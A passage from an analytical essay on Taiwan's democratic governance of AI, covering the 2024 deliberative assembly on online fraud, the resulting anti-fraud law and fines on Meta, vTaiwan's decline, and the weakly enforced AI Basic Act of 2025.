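Tang says that the assembly changed the law. Two laws soon followed the assembly, one on digital signatures in May 2024 and the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act in July. The second requires platforms to disclose who publishes and who pays for each advertisement, and to label deepfakes of real people (Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*). According to Global Compliance News (2024), the ministry designated four foreign platform operators that must comply. By its own account, the ministry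 had fined Meta a total of NT$18.5 million (about US$600,000) by the summer of 2025.

Tang says that more than 85% of participants were happy with a bundle of policies, that the rest could live with it, and "so, it became law". But in its own account, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reports support for each proposal separately, mentions no vote on a bundle, and says only that the results align with the cabinet's draft anti-fraud bill. The ministry's *Conversation with Stanford Graduate Students* records Tang explaining the digital-signature rules as part of the bill four days after the assembly, so officials had very likely drafted them before it met. The assembly probably lent public support to bills the government already wanted, which is a useful form of democratic input but a smaller one than writing the bills.

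On Ovadya and colleagues' scale, the assembly was at level 1, like the companies' exercises, because the ministry could interpret the recommendations as it liked. But an elected legislature then passed the rules, and Meta had to obey them.

The law's effects are hard to measure. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs counted more than 30,000 fake celebrity advertisements a week in May 2024 and fewer than 1,000 a week about a year later, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Tang credits the law and has called the problem of deepfake investment scams "all but solved". The ministry credits its own AI scanning, and both may have helped. But the drop was in only one kind of advertisement. The ministry warned that fraudsters keep changing their tactics, and its fraud-reporting site has received more than one million reports, according to its *United Against Fraud*.

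Critics also object to the law's effect on human rights. Peter Cui of vTaiwan, a volunteer group that organises online deliberation, says legislators mostly pushed human rights aside while giving the government more power against fraud (People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI*). Freedom House still rates Taiwan's internet among the freest in Asia, but it is concerned about surveillance and about officials blocking websites without enough transparency.

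### How much deliberation is left

vTaiwan shows how such influence can fade. It began as a joint project with the government, after protests in 2014 over a trade agreement with China. More than 200,000 people used it to help shape 26 pieces of national legislation, as Noveck, in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*, recalls. But one of its creators, the former legislator Jason Hsu, said the government had not used it for any major decision since 2018. Because nothing obliged the government to adopt the results, he said, "legislators don't take it seriously".

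Five to seven active volunteers now run vTaiwan without direct government support, and about 50 people come to each event. Most are well educated and between 20 and 40. The group uses ChatGPT and Claude to sort opinions, but finds them less reliable in traditional Chinese. In one discussion of fraud, an AI tool turned the word "driver", which is also slang for someone who collects money for scammers, into "basic labor of the fraud gangsters". The shortage of Taiwanese data that prompted TAIDE therefore also affects deliberation.

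Tang left the ministry in May 2024, when Lai's government took office. The ministry had promised more assemblies like the one in March. Yet when it assessed AI's effects on human rights in early 2026, it relied on 38 questionnaires from experts and officials and on a few meetings. The legislature had allowed three months for the assessment, and the ministry admits it could not adequately include the first-hand views of the people AI affects most. Some participants in the 2024 assembly had asked the government not to rely on experts in this way.

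### The AI Basic Act

The legislature passed the AI Basic Act on 23 December 2025, and it took effect on 14 January 2026. Opposition parties could block Lai's budgets, so the Act presumably needed some of their votes. It has 20 articles and seven principles: sustainability, human autonomy, privacy, security, transparency, fairness and accountability. Article 4 includes respect for the rule of law and democratic values.

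The AI Act sets no penalty for ignoring these principles, gives citizens no right they can enforce, and creates no independent overseer. Suppose a city office in Taichung uses AI to refuse a woman a housing subsidy and cannot explain why. She can appeal under ordinary administrative law, as she could before, but the Act gives her nothing more to rely on. The Taiwan Association for Human Rights called the Act "a castle in the air without stairs", and the Judicial Reform Foundation, a Taiwanese rights group, compared it to a white paper on industrial policy.

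The Act does more for companies. It provides subsidies and tax incentives and exempts research and development from the rules on liability for high-risk AI. Where existing laws conflict with the Act, Article 11 gives priority to new technology, as long as the basic principles are met. Mok and Chu (2026), in *Taiwan’s AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia*, see this as a strength that lowers costs and leaves room for later rules. But they find it unclear what role civil society will have in writing or monitoring those rules, whereas the Act gives industry seats on the national AI committee.

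In the assembly, 83.5% of participants wanted the government to suspend AI systems that broke its standards, and 79.4% wanted an independent civic group to oversee fact-checking. The Act includes neither measure, although it could lead to stricter rules later. This doesn't show that legislators overruled the participants, who had considered online platforms rather than a general AI law. The National Human Rights Commission did pass on some public input by including points from a vTaiwan event in its advice on the draft.

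Taiwan's voters have not always wanted stricter rules. In 2022 a regulator proposed a law modelled on the EU's Digital Services Act, then shelved it after strong public opposition on free speech grounds. MediaLaws also attributes the mildness of Taiwan's AI Act to a long tradition of cooperation between government and industry, and to the wish to attract AI business for security reasons. A democracy can reasonably choose light rules, but then the principles written into its law are not evidence that its AI respects them.

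The Act gives the government until January 2028 to revise other laws. Morrison Foerster notes that the ministry has already published a first framework for classifying risks. If later rules impose duties and penalties for the highest risks, the Act's democratic principles will begin to have some force.

### Which senses helped one another

In one clear case, Taiwan's political freedom improved how its models behaved. Ordinary users found the faults in CKIP-Llama-2-7b and published them, which got the model withdrawn. In a country where mocking the leader is dangerous, fewer people would have reported an embarrassing answer about him. The withdrawal was due more to free speech than to the model's Taiwanese origin, which had not prevented the faults.

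Meta and Google give away the weights of some models, so a team with 72 chips could adapt one to Taiwan. But mainland Chinese data is also free to download, and that is how the wrong national day got into a model. Free materials gave Taiwan more control only when somebody checked them.

The 447 participants could not compel anyone themselves. Their deliberation had force because elected legislators passed rules that now bind Meta. This worked when the government already agreed with the participants, but vTaiwan's decline suggests that deliberation is much less effective when the government has lost interest.

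Taiwan's chips did little to make AI democratic in the other senses, and may have weakened one of them. Its legislature chose an AI law without penalties partly to keep Taiwan indispensable to the world's AI industry. That strategy was meant to protect Taiwan's democracy from outside threats, but it has left citizens with fewer legal protections against AI.
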